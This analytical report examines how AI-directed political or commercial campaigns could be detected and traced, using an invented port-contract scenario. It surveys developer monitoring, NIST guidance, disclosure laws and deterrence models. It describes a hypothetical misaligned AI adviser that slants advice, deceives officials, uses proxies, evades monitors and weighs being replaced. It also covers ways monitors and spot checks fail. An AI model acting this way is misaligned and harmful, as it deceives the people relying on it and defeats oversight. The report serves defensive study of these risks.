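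Outsiders could do some of this work by running test accounts and asking volunteers to share their chats. Only the developer could compare private conversations on a large scale, and this has drawbacks and limits.

### Nine movements and five hundred mistakes

Even a good test would mostly flag innocent groups if AI-directed movements were rare. In an invented example, a country has 10,000 political and social movements, and an AI system directs 10 of them. A test catches 90% of the AI-directed movements and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 9 AI-directed movements and about 500 others. Investigators then test the flagged movements again, using a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. This leaves about 8 AI-directed movements and 25 others.

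| Stage | AI-directed movements | Other movements |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged by the first test | 9 | About 500 |
| Flagged by both tests | About 8 | About 25 |

After the first test, only about one flagged movement in 57 is AI-directed. After the second, it is about one in four, which is enough to justify a closer look but not nearly enough to accuse anyone. Real tests would probably do worse, because their mistakes wouldn't be independent. If every member of a disability group used the same chatbot to write their letters, the group could easily fail both a test of its wording and a test of its members' advice.

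People who worry about free association therefore have a strong case. An official who treated the first list as a list of suspects would investigate about 500 genuine movements to find nine others. People might leave a group, or never join it, if they thought the state was reading its members' messages. The US Supreme Court recognised this danger in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because members had lost jobs and faced violence after their names came out in the past.

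Governments could also misuse the accusation. Rulers have invented coup plots to get rid of rivals, and they could easily claim that an AI was directing any opposition whose members used chatbots. The members would struggle to disprove this because they can't inspect the model.

The objection still applies in the nine cases where the test is right. The members have broken no law by listening to an AI system, and some of their demands may be fair. The port residents' objections to the road were accurate regardless of who had researched them, and the council would still owe the residents an answer.

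But the objection is much weaker against an investigation of the model. If the 509 flagged movements relied on five models, testers could examine those models without asking for any membership lists. They could send each model invented questions and look for unrequested political advice. A false alarm would take up some of a company's time and money, but no citizen would have to explain her opinions to the police. Investigators would need a court's permission to read real conversations, and they should have to show why testing the model wasn't enough.

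If the tests did find an AI organiser, the members would deserve to know. Some might leave, particularly if the AI had invented supporters or hidden its own interest in the result. Others would carry on because they had always cared about the cause, and they would be entitled to. The developer could remove the planner by withdrawing the model, but members who loved it might see this as an attack on a friend. GPT-4o's users once got their model restored without any proven plan behind them, and a system that had spent years preparing its followers for its withdrawal might have a better chance of being restored.

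## Monitoring by AI developers and governments

A developer that compared private conversations might see most of a campaign, while everyone else saw only a fragment. In the port case, the official has an assessment of two bids, the employee has emails from a consultancy, and the residents have letters from a volunteer. If one company's model wrote all of them on its own computers, the company may hold all the text, unless its contracts forbid keeping it. The company can also rerun the model, examine its inner workings and withdraw it.

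However, developers designed much of their monitoring to catch customers who misuse a model. In an AI-directed campaign, the official, the residents and most of the other people involved would make innocent requests, so the warning sign would be in what the model urged them to do.

### Looking for the person behind the account

Anthropic's monitoring detected a hacking group that was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsors the group, which it calls GTG-1002. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* reports that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently.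 The hackers got past Claude's safety features by pretending to be a security firm testing defences.

Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies. It also added classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations by type, to recognise similar attacks, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

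Encouragingly, the developer noticed this campaign even though a model carried out most of it. But people directed the campaign, so the developer could ban their accounts and see through their false story. In the port case, people believe false stories that the model tells them.

Anthropic's usual procedure also directs investigators towards a human. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that they review suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where they can, and ban the accounts. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Its September 2026 misuse report covers seven kinds of harm, all involving customers' use of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists them as cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological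 misuse, fraud and illicit distillation.

If a developer used this procedure on the port adviser's emails to the employee, it would find that the account belonged to the port authority. The developer might ban the authority, but the same model would keep advising other ports.

Developers can also find patterns that no single account would show. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which could pass for a busy customer's use. But the people behind those accounts shared a purpose and probably left similar traces. People whom a model was steering would be strangers to one another with genuine accounts, so investigators would have to look for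 similarities in the model's replies.

### What 1.5 million conversations revealed

The closest existing research on what a model does to its users is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers. The team looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, or write them a public comment that doesn't express their real view.

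Transcripts rarely show what somebody values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those with malicious users. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the potential for harm in the rest from none to severe and described what had happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, so the researchers could see common patterns without reading anyone's chats.

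About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it. The 0.048% and 0.018% figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

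Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

Most of the distortion came from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and users often sought this agreement. That looks more like flattery than a campaign, in which the model would probably lead the user. But the study wasn't designed to find campaigns, and it rated each transcript separately. A model that tried to influence one person over six months, or gave the same odd advice to unconnected people, could have been rated harmless in every transcript.

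The method would probably miss the port adviser too. The study covered consumer chats, and the port authority is a business customer. Even if the study had included the authority's conversations, the first screen might have discarded a comparison of crane maintenance as technical. The transcript also would not have shown Opus 4.5 that Bidder B's cranes were more reliable than the adviser claimed.

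### Counting what the model brings up

A search for steering could reuse the grouping step but look instead for recommendations the model makes when nobody has asked. Suppose a developer counts the model's unrequested mentions of 1,000 local campaigns, each of which would give AI systems more control over something. Each campaign normally gets about 100 mentions a month. If the mentions are independent, chance typically moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10, its square root.

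A misaligned model now adds 3,000 mentions a month. The table compares putting them all into one campaign with spreading them evenly.

| What the developer counts | Normal mentions | Mentions with steering | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign that gets all the extra mentions | 100 | 3,100 | 10 |
| One campaign when the model spreads them evenly | 100 | 103 | 10 |
| All 1,000 campaigns together | 100,000 | 103,000 | 316 |

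Nobody would notice 103 mentions instead of 100 for a single campaign, but across all the campaigns the excess is more than nine times the typical variation. The developer would find it only if somebody grouped the campaigns by whether they gave AI systems more control.

Real counts would be much noisier than this. If news of a port strike moved the total by 5%, the change would hide an excess of 3%. Comparing the model with an older version would help only if the older one had no similar bias.

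### Forethought's measures when nobody gives the orders

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes ways to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. One of the main risks it describes is secret loyalty, in which someone trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. Several of the proposals would also help against an AI acting without human direction, though not always for the reason Forethought gives.

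| Measure | Use against a human plotter | Use when the AI is the plotter |
|---|---|---|
| Review logs across many sessions | Finds a user whose requests add up to a coup | Useful if reviewers group the logs by model as well as by user |
| Audit the model for hidden objectives | Finds a loyalty that somebody trained into it | Useful, but there may be no suspicious training code to find |
| Record a digital fingerprint of the model after training | Shows whether somebody has altered it since | Little help if it was misaligned from the start |
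| Have the AI alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup | Exposes the person who asked | Little help, because nobody asks |
| Use AI from several independent projects | Limits what one secretly loyal system can do | Useful unless the systems share the same aim |

The log review needs the biggest change. Forethought points out that some misuse is hard to recognise in a single session, because planning a coup can look like ordinary lobbying, so it wants reviewers to compare a user's activity with her official duties. The port official would pass this check, since comparing bids is her job. Reviewers would instead have to compare the adviser's activity with its duties, which didn't include writing to residents.

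Audits for hidden objectives carry over best to a campaign directed by an AI, because they examine the model regardless of what its users want. Forethought proposes giving auditors access to the model's inner workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its change history. The change history could expose an executive who had inserted a secret loyalty. But if a misaligned aim emerged by accident, every change might have an innocent explanation, and auditors would have to rely more on examining the model itself.

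### Outsiders inside the laboratory

Forethought prefers independent auditors, since a company that audits itself has a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too.

An embedded evaluator could be much more useful than a visiting one. A visitor usually sees the records a company has chosen to prepare, but someone who works there every day might hear that a colleague had found something strange and ask for the logs. The company would still control her access, though, and might limit what she could publish. She would also need to see how customers use the released model, because she couldn't find out what the port adviser was doing by testing the next model before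 its release.

Companies could also compare findings. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this continuing exchange of safety knowledge from a formal report to a government body. The distinction matters because a developer may have only a puzzling pattern, such as a model that keeps recommending automated ports. It could ask a competitor to test its own model with the same questions, without sending any customer's conversations.

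### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices that give the US government's first definition of an AI agent acting outside its instructions. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The GTG-1002 attacks would not count, because hackers directed them.

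This definition fits part of the port case well. The guidance lists unauthorised contact with outsiders and unauthorised payments as examples, and the adviser made both when it bought Bidder B's prices. The slanted assessment is harder to classify, because the port authority had asked for one. The slant might break an implicit rule that advice should be honest, but somebody would first have to notice it.

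Under this definition, investigators must also rule out human instructions before they can be sure how to classify an incident. An agent that follows hidden instructions in a document doesn't count as acting uninstructed. If the port adviser had planted such instructions for another company's agent, that company might look for a human attacker and never trace the instructions to the adviser.

Some of the practices would help a great deal with tracing. Operators should preserve the model, its reasoning and even the actions that their controls blocked, and check whether similar agents were involved. If the adviser's supplier had kept the model, for example, investigators could rerun it on altered bids. Operators should also place "canaries", bait such as a fake password, where an agent will touch it only if it has gone somewhere it isn't allowed.

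But the guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's particular concern with unreleased systems that have "reduced safeguards". The port authority could still apply the practices to its adviser. The guidance is even less intended for the people an agent deals with, and Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does tell operators to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. Bidder B might get such a notice, but the residents probably wouldn't, because the adviser only sent them letters.

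Guidance for AI systems in everyday use is less developed. NIST (2026) reviewed the monitoring of released systems in March and recorded repeated calls for more guidance. At a NIST workshop in May, participants warned that ordinary network monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour. They also said investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because a model can answer differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate advice on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

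### When a developer has to tell the government

Some reporting is compulsory. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025.

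California's law comes closest to covering an AI-directed campaign. It covers cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The port adviser deceived a customer's official, not its developer. A lease for one terminal would also fall far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

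The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An AI system trying to control a port might not cause any such disruption, because it would have good reason to keep the port running smoothly.

A US Senate bill would add a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents at the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. But as with the false police tip, most of the delay may come before the developer notices anything, and a reporting deadline wouldn't shorten that.

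### Who reads the logs

A developer may not want to find a campaign run by its own model. Exposing foreign hackers makes it look vigilant, but announcing that its model had been recruiting customers might force it to withdraw the product. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a company that trains its models to earn good ratings could make the problem worse without meaning to. Anthropic published this unflattering result, which shows that commercial interest doesn't always prevent disclosure, but outsiders can't tell what other companies have chosen not to look for.

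The volume of conversations also makes monitoring difficult. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustrative figure for a large chatbot. If each reader could manage 200 conversations a day, reading them all would take 500,000 people. Sampling needs fewer readers but tends to miss rare behaviour. If a model steered the user in one conversation in 100,000, it would do so 1,000 times a day, yet a random sample of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one of those cases.

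Developers therefore use models to read the logs. In the Anthropic study, Claude models rated other Claude models' conversations. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test because there were only four levels. A rater that always answered "mild" would have failed only on conversations that humans had rated severe.

A model that shared the campaign's aim could also leave the important conversations out of its summaries. Forethought similarly argues that a single dominant AI project's audits would be unreliable, because the auditing systems might themselves be secretly loyal. The October guidance recommends checking key facts with humans and with models from a different family. It also warns that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI reported in September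 2026 that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

Closer monitoring raises the same privacy problem as agent logs. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, suggest storing evidence in layers, so that only certain people can open the most sensitive records. A developer could start with counts and summaries, and ask for individual conversations only after finding an excess it couldn't explain. But it would have to link one person's conversations over several months to detect slow persuasion. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts.

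None of this monitoring works if people run an open-weight model on their own computers, because the developer never receives their conversations. Publishing the weights also lets any researcher examine the model's inner workings without asking the company for access. A researcher who found a hidden aim could warn people about it, but the developer still couldn't find out whom the copies had been advising.

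## Would an AI-directed campaign be easier or harder to detect than a human one?

A developer that suspects one of its models can read the model's old conversations, run it again and compare the results, which no police force can do with a human suspect. But an AI system might write the briefings for the people investigating it, and a human plotter rarely gets that chance. People who have thought about this disagree on which matters more, often because they have different AI systems in mind.

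The closest published analysis is Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?*, which compares human spies inside an AI company with "schemers", AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims there. The researchers tentatively thought that spies were more likely to appear (about 80%, against 25% for schemers), but that schemers would be more concerning if they did appear. The analysis covers a company's own staff and models, whereas the port adviser works for a customer, so its developer would have less control over it.

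### A suspect that investigators can record and rerun

An AI may have fewer chances to plot in secret than a human spy. Redwood Research points out that spies can meet outside work, search the internet unobserved and get help from a foreign government. A company can, at least in principle, record everything a model reads and writes. Police who had a year of such records on a human plotter would have little need for an informer.

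Only those who hold the record have this advantage. Bidder B can't read the port adviser's log, and a copy running on a rented server may not keep a log. An AI system has no right to privacy, but the people it talks to do, and reading its half of a conversation usually means reading theirs. Someone also has to check the records, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip in its own.

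Repeated testing may be a bigger advantage than recording. A spy offered a suspicious bargain will remember it and be more careful next time, whereas testers can make a model the same offer a thousand times without it remembering the earlier ones. Paul Martin, a former director of security for the UK Parliament, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute make a similar point in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which compares human insiders with AI ones. They describe language models as "endlessly patient" test subjects.

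Suppose a model would accept an improper offer once in 200 tries. A single test has a 0.5% chance of revealing this, but 1,000 independent tests have a 99.3% chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). That would be a large improvement on vetting interviews. However, a model that can tell a test from real work might refuse all 1,000 test offers and then accept a real one.

Testers also have to know what to offer. Martin and Mercer note that security staff still struggle to predict who will become an insider, despite more than a century of research into human behaviour. No comparable body of research exists for AI systems.

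### People who can refuse or talk

An AI system needs people to sign leases, open doors and carry things, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. Martin and Mercer say limited physical reach is one of the main differences between AI and human insiders, though they expect robots and drones to reduce it.

People disagree about how long this protection will last. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) reports two forecasts of when AI systems could run factories, mines and robots without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thinks it could happen within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. If Lee is right, an AI system that gained power soon would need a very large number of people to keep cooperating for decades, which would give them a lot of time to notice that it was in charge.

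But proxies can reveal only what they know, so the need for many of them makes a campaign easier to notice but helps much less with tracing it. The same is true of a coup plot split into small tasks.

### Whether society resists newcomers to power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026) reports an argument between its author and a friend. The friend thought that power is something like an efficient market, because somebody would already have used any easy way to get it. He also thought that while a computer can be hacked suddenly, people in a society notice strange events, adapt to new tricks and push back.

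An AI system that found a new way to influence ministers would be competing with lobbyists, parties and foreign governments that have long looked for such methods themselves. If they started losing influence, they would want to know why.

The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte had all taken power, so a superintelligent AI could do it through a human proxy or, more realistically, "a portfolio of human proxies". It could back many ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress. Lenin failed for years until a war created an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for one. The author doesn't expect a takeover to happen this way, because faster routes seem likelier, but offers the scenario as proof that persuasion could be enough.

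These examples are good evidence that society doesn't always resist in time, but they tell us little about detection because none of the three men was hidden. The author notes that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Their opponents noticed them but failed to stop them. The author also concedes that most people with similar ambitions fail, so three famous successes can't show how often resistance works.

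The portfolio does show how an AI system could avoid much of the resistance. Suppose it advises twelve rising politicians, and voters turn against one of them because they find him frightening. Society has reacted as the friend would expect, but against the politician rather than the AI system, which still advises the other eleven.

Some commenters doubted that the persuasion would be so easy. One suggested that AI might take longer to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics, because evolution has shaped human minds far more for persuasion. Another thought that cult leaders such as Charles Manson had relied on drugs and power games, which arguments alone couldn't replace. The text experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues weaken the first doubt, since AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters. They do little to weaken the second, because the effects largely faded within months and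 the researchers didn't ask anyone to join anything.

### No motive and no meetings

An AI-directed campaign could be harder to detect than a human one because investigators might have no motive or meetings to find. ISACA's *the unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat*, an article from a professional association for IT auditors, warns that "AI systems do not need motive to create catastrophic outcomes." The article is about systems with too much access, not secret plots, but a plot would make the problem worse because the people an AI deceived into helping it would have no guilty motive either and wouldn't need to meet one another. Martin and Mercer add that an AI insider would work faster than a person, might be hard to understand because it is so unlike one, and may have read about every known insider case during its training.

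Much of this is right, though reading old cases may help less than it seems. Published cases are mostly about spies who were caught, so they include many mistakes to avoid but very little about the methods of spies who were never caught.

A campaign can also show a pattern without a human motive, because a misaligned AI system has an aim and the results of its campaign should tend to serve it. If five unrelated contracts all reduce human sign-off and put more equipment under the same software, an auditor could notice this without finding any unexplained payments, but she would have to check who gained control instead of who gained money. One contract wouldn't be enough evidence, because cities also automate ports for legitimate reasons.

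Keeping proxies apart can also make a campaign easier to detect. The AI system then has to do all the coordinating itself, in messages that its developer may hold, whereas human conspirators can make their most important plans in conversations that leave no record.

### Many attempts

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post, argues that an AI system would need to succeed only occasionally, while people might have to be vigilant all the time. The portfolio of politicians relies on the same advantage, since a hundred attempts have a good chance of producing one success if each failure does little damage.

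This depends on a failed attempt doing little harm to the campaign. Redwood Research argues that catching a scheming model even once could help enormously, because investigators can then run experiments on it, and other copies may well share any fault they find. Catching one spy, by contrast, may leave the others in place.

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and a chance *t* that somebody traces it to the AI system and ends the campaign. Otherwise nothing happens and the system tries again. The chance that the system eventually succeeds is 2% / (2% + *t*).

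If nobody ever traces an attempt, the AI system will eventually succeed. If *t* is 2%, the chance of eventual success falls to 50%, and if *t* is 8%, it falls to 20%. At 8%, investigators would stop four out of five campaigns even though they would learn nothing from 90% of the attempts. Persistence therefore helps the AI system less than it first appears to, provided that a trace ends the campaign. If the police only arrest the proxies, *t* is zero no matter how many people they arrest. It is also close to zero if copies of the system can continue the campaign elsewhere.

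### When the investigators ask the same adviser

The most worrying argument on this side is that an AI could mislead the people who are supposed to detect its campaign. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a politician whose AI adviser wants her to distrust a longtime human aide, so it tells her that he is undermining her. A think tank report supports the claim, her chief of staff has noticed him missing work, and constituents write in to complain about an issue that he told her to ignore. Much of this evidence comes from the same AI system, directly or through people who rely on it. When she asks for the case against the accusation, the adviser gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

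The politician is being careful by checking a claim against several sources, but she has no easy way to see that the sources aren't separate.

One commenter wasn't convinced that this would be a big problem unless the AI was superintelligent. Politicians already depend on technical experts who exaggerate the dangers in their field or have political biases. They sometimes trust these experts too much or too little, but this "has not been deadly to democracies." The commenter expected AI advisers to cause roughly similar trouble, unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to the AIs on almost everything.

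The post's author replied that human experts had been fairly harmless because each could influence only a few decision-makers, and the decision-makers still did most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI system could advise a whole government and summarise the documents its members would use to check that advice. The author had in mind systems that outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold.

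After that clarification, the commenter agreed that the temptation to defer to the AI on every strategic question would probably be large, but thought it misleading to call this persuasion because the temptation would come from the AI's competence.

Someone who searches an AI adviser's messages for flattery, pressure or emotional appeals might find none, even if the adviser is misleading an official. A competent adviser can give 99 accurate answers and slant the hundredth. If the official independently checks 5% of its recommendations at random, she has only a 5% chance of checking the slanted one. Martin and Mercer similarly warn that a mostly accurate model may be able to get away with one very damaging lie.

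Human experts can correct one another. If a treasury economist exaggerates a danger, an economist at the central bank may say so. A government that takes all its advice from one AI system loses that protection. Redwood Research uses spies to make the same contrast. It is very unlikely that even 10% of a company's staff are spies, so a randomly chosen colleague is usually a safe reviewer. But if one copy of a model is scheming, the copy that reviews its work may well be scheming too.

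A rival AI system could expose the lie about the aide, but *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* gives reasons to doubt that one would by default. The rival would have to want to expose the lie, be in a position to see it, and convince the politician. She might instead decide that AI systems sometimes disagree, and carry on as before. Or she might trust both systems less and lose ground to a colleague who trusted his AI and worked faster.

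A real case from the same discussion is slightly more encouraging. A British police force barred Israeli football fans from a match, and its decision cited an earlier away match by their team that an AI tool had made up. Outsiders later found the error because they could check whether the earlier match had taken place. A forecast that Bidder B's cranes will break down 8% of the time is much harder to disprove.

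### What an AI would lose if somebody caught it

Besides exposing campaigns already under way, safeguards might deter an AI system from starting one if it expected to be caught. Martin and Mercer recommend deterring outsiders by persuading them that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider would fail. Their recommendation doesn't cover an AI system that is plotting for itself, since no outsider is involved.

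The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed a framework, set out in an earlier version in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, that can cover deterring the AI itself. He compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, roughly as an employee might decide whether to steal $10 million from her company. She would consider how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money, how she feels about lying and stealing, how likely she is to get away with it, and how bad it would be to get caught.

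Suppose that control of the terminal is worth 100 points to the port adviser, and carrying on with its ordinary work is worth 40. If somebody traces the campaign in time, the port authority withdraws the adviser, which is worth 0. Otherwise, the campaign succeeds. Having to deceive people subtracts 10 points in either case. If *d* is the chance that somebody traces the campaign in time, the campaign's expected value is 100 × (1 − *d*) − 10.

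If *d* is 30%, the campaign is worth 60 points and the adviser goes ahead. If *d* is 55%, it is worth 35, and the adviser does better by comparing bids honestly. So safeguards that would miss almost half of all campaigns could still prevent this one. The table shows how much tracing is needed to deter the adviser in other situations.

| The adviser's situation | Ordinary work | Success | Cost of deceiving people | Chance of tracing needed to deter it |
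|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 40 | 100 | 10 | Over 50% |
| It values its ordinary work more | 70 | 100 | 10 | Over 20% |
| It doesn't mind deceiving people | 40 | 100 | 0 | Over 60% |
| It wants the terminal much more | 40 | 400 | 10 | Over 87.5% |
| The authority is about to replace it | 0 | 100 | 10 | Over 90% |

Carlsmith argues that people have paid too little attention to combining measures like these. Societies keep crime down by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither has to work perfectly. In the table, better tracing is an example of the first approach and a dislike of deceiving people is an example of the second.

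Deterrence mostly fails in the case described in the last row. An adviser that expects the authority to replace it next month loses nothing if it is caught, because it will be gone anyway. If it also didn't mind deceiving people, any chance of success would make the campaign worthwhile. Developers replace their models often, so this situation could be common, at least for systems that care about their own survival. A system that cared only about its aim might accept being replaced by a model with the same aim, and it too might lose little by being caught.

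The example also assumes that the adviser knows *d*. An overconfident system would go ahead when it shouldn't, just as overconfident burglars do. Some systems might not weigh their choices this way at all. A system so capable that it was almost certain to succeed could ignore the consequences of failure, which is why *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* so heavily emphasizes how easy a takeover would be.

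A more practical difficulty is that detecting a crime helps only if investigators trace it back to the AI. If the police arrest just the employee who sold the prices, the AI adviser loses one proxy but remains in use.

Slanted advice is even harder to deter. If somebody notices that the crane forecast is wrong, the authority will probably treat it as a mistake and ask for a new one, so the adviser risks very little by slanting it. Rerunning the adviser on altered bids could raise that risk, because repeated slants in the same direction would be hard to explain as chance errors.

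### Four versions of the port adviser

Whether the campaign would be easier to detect than a human one therefore depends on how capable the AI is and who can read its logs. The table compares four versions of the port adviser with a human fixer who wanted the same lease and used the same proxies. The ratings are rough judgments, since nobody has measured any of this.

| Version of the adviser | Noticing that something is wrong | Tracing it to whoever planned it |
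|---|---|---|
| Clumsy, with logs that an independent body reads | Easier | Much easier |
| Clumsy, with no logs that outsiders can get | About the same | Harder |
| Very capable, with logs that an independent body reads | Harder | Easier, once somebody suspects it |
| Very capable, with no logs that outsiders can get | Harder | Much harder |

A clumsy AI adviser would make mistakes that a human fixer wouldn't, such as sending ten follow-up emails in an afternoon. With good logs, an investigator could trace those emails to the AI in a day. Without good logs, the emails would still look strange, but the investigator would have no workplace, associates or personal history to help identify the sender.

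The very capable adviser with good logs would probably be harder to notice than a human fixer, because it gives the official no reason to complain. But anyone who did become suspicious could run the adviser again on different bids and read everything it had written, which they could never do with the fixer.

That advantage disappears if nobody outside can read the logs, or if their only reader is another copy of the same model.

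Rescoring bids without the adviser's help would work better if an audit office chose the contracts at random. Nobody would have to suspect the adviser first, and the adviser wouldn't know which contracts the auditors would pick.
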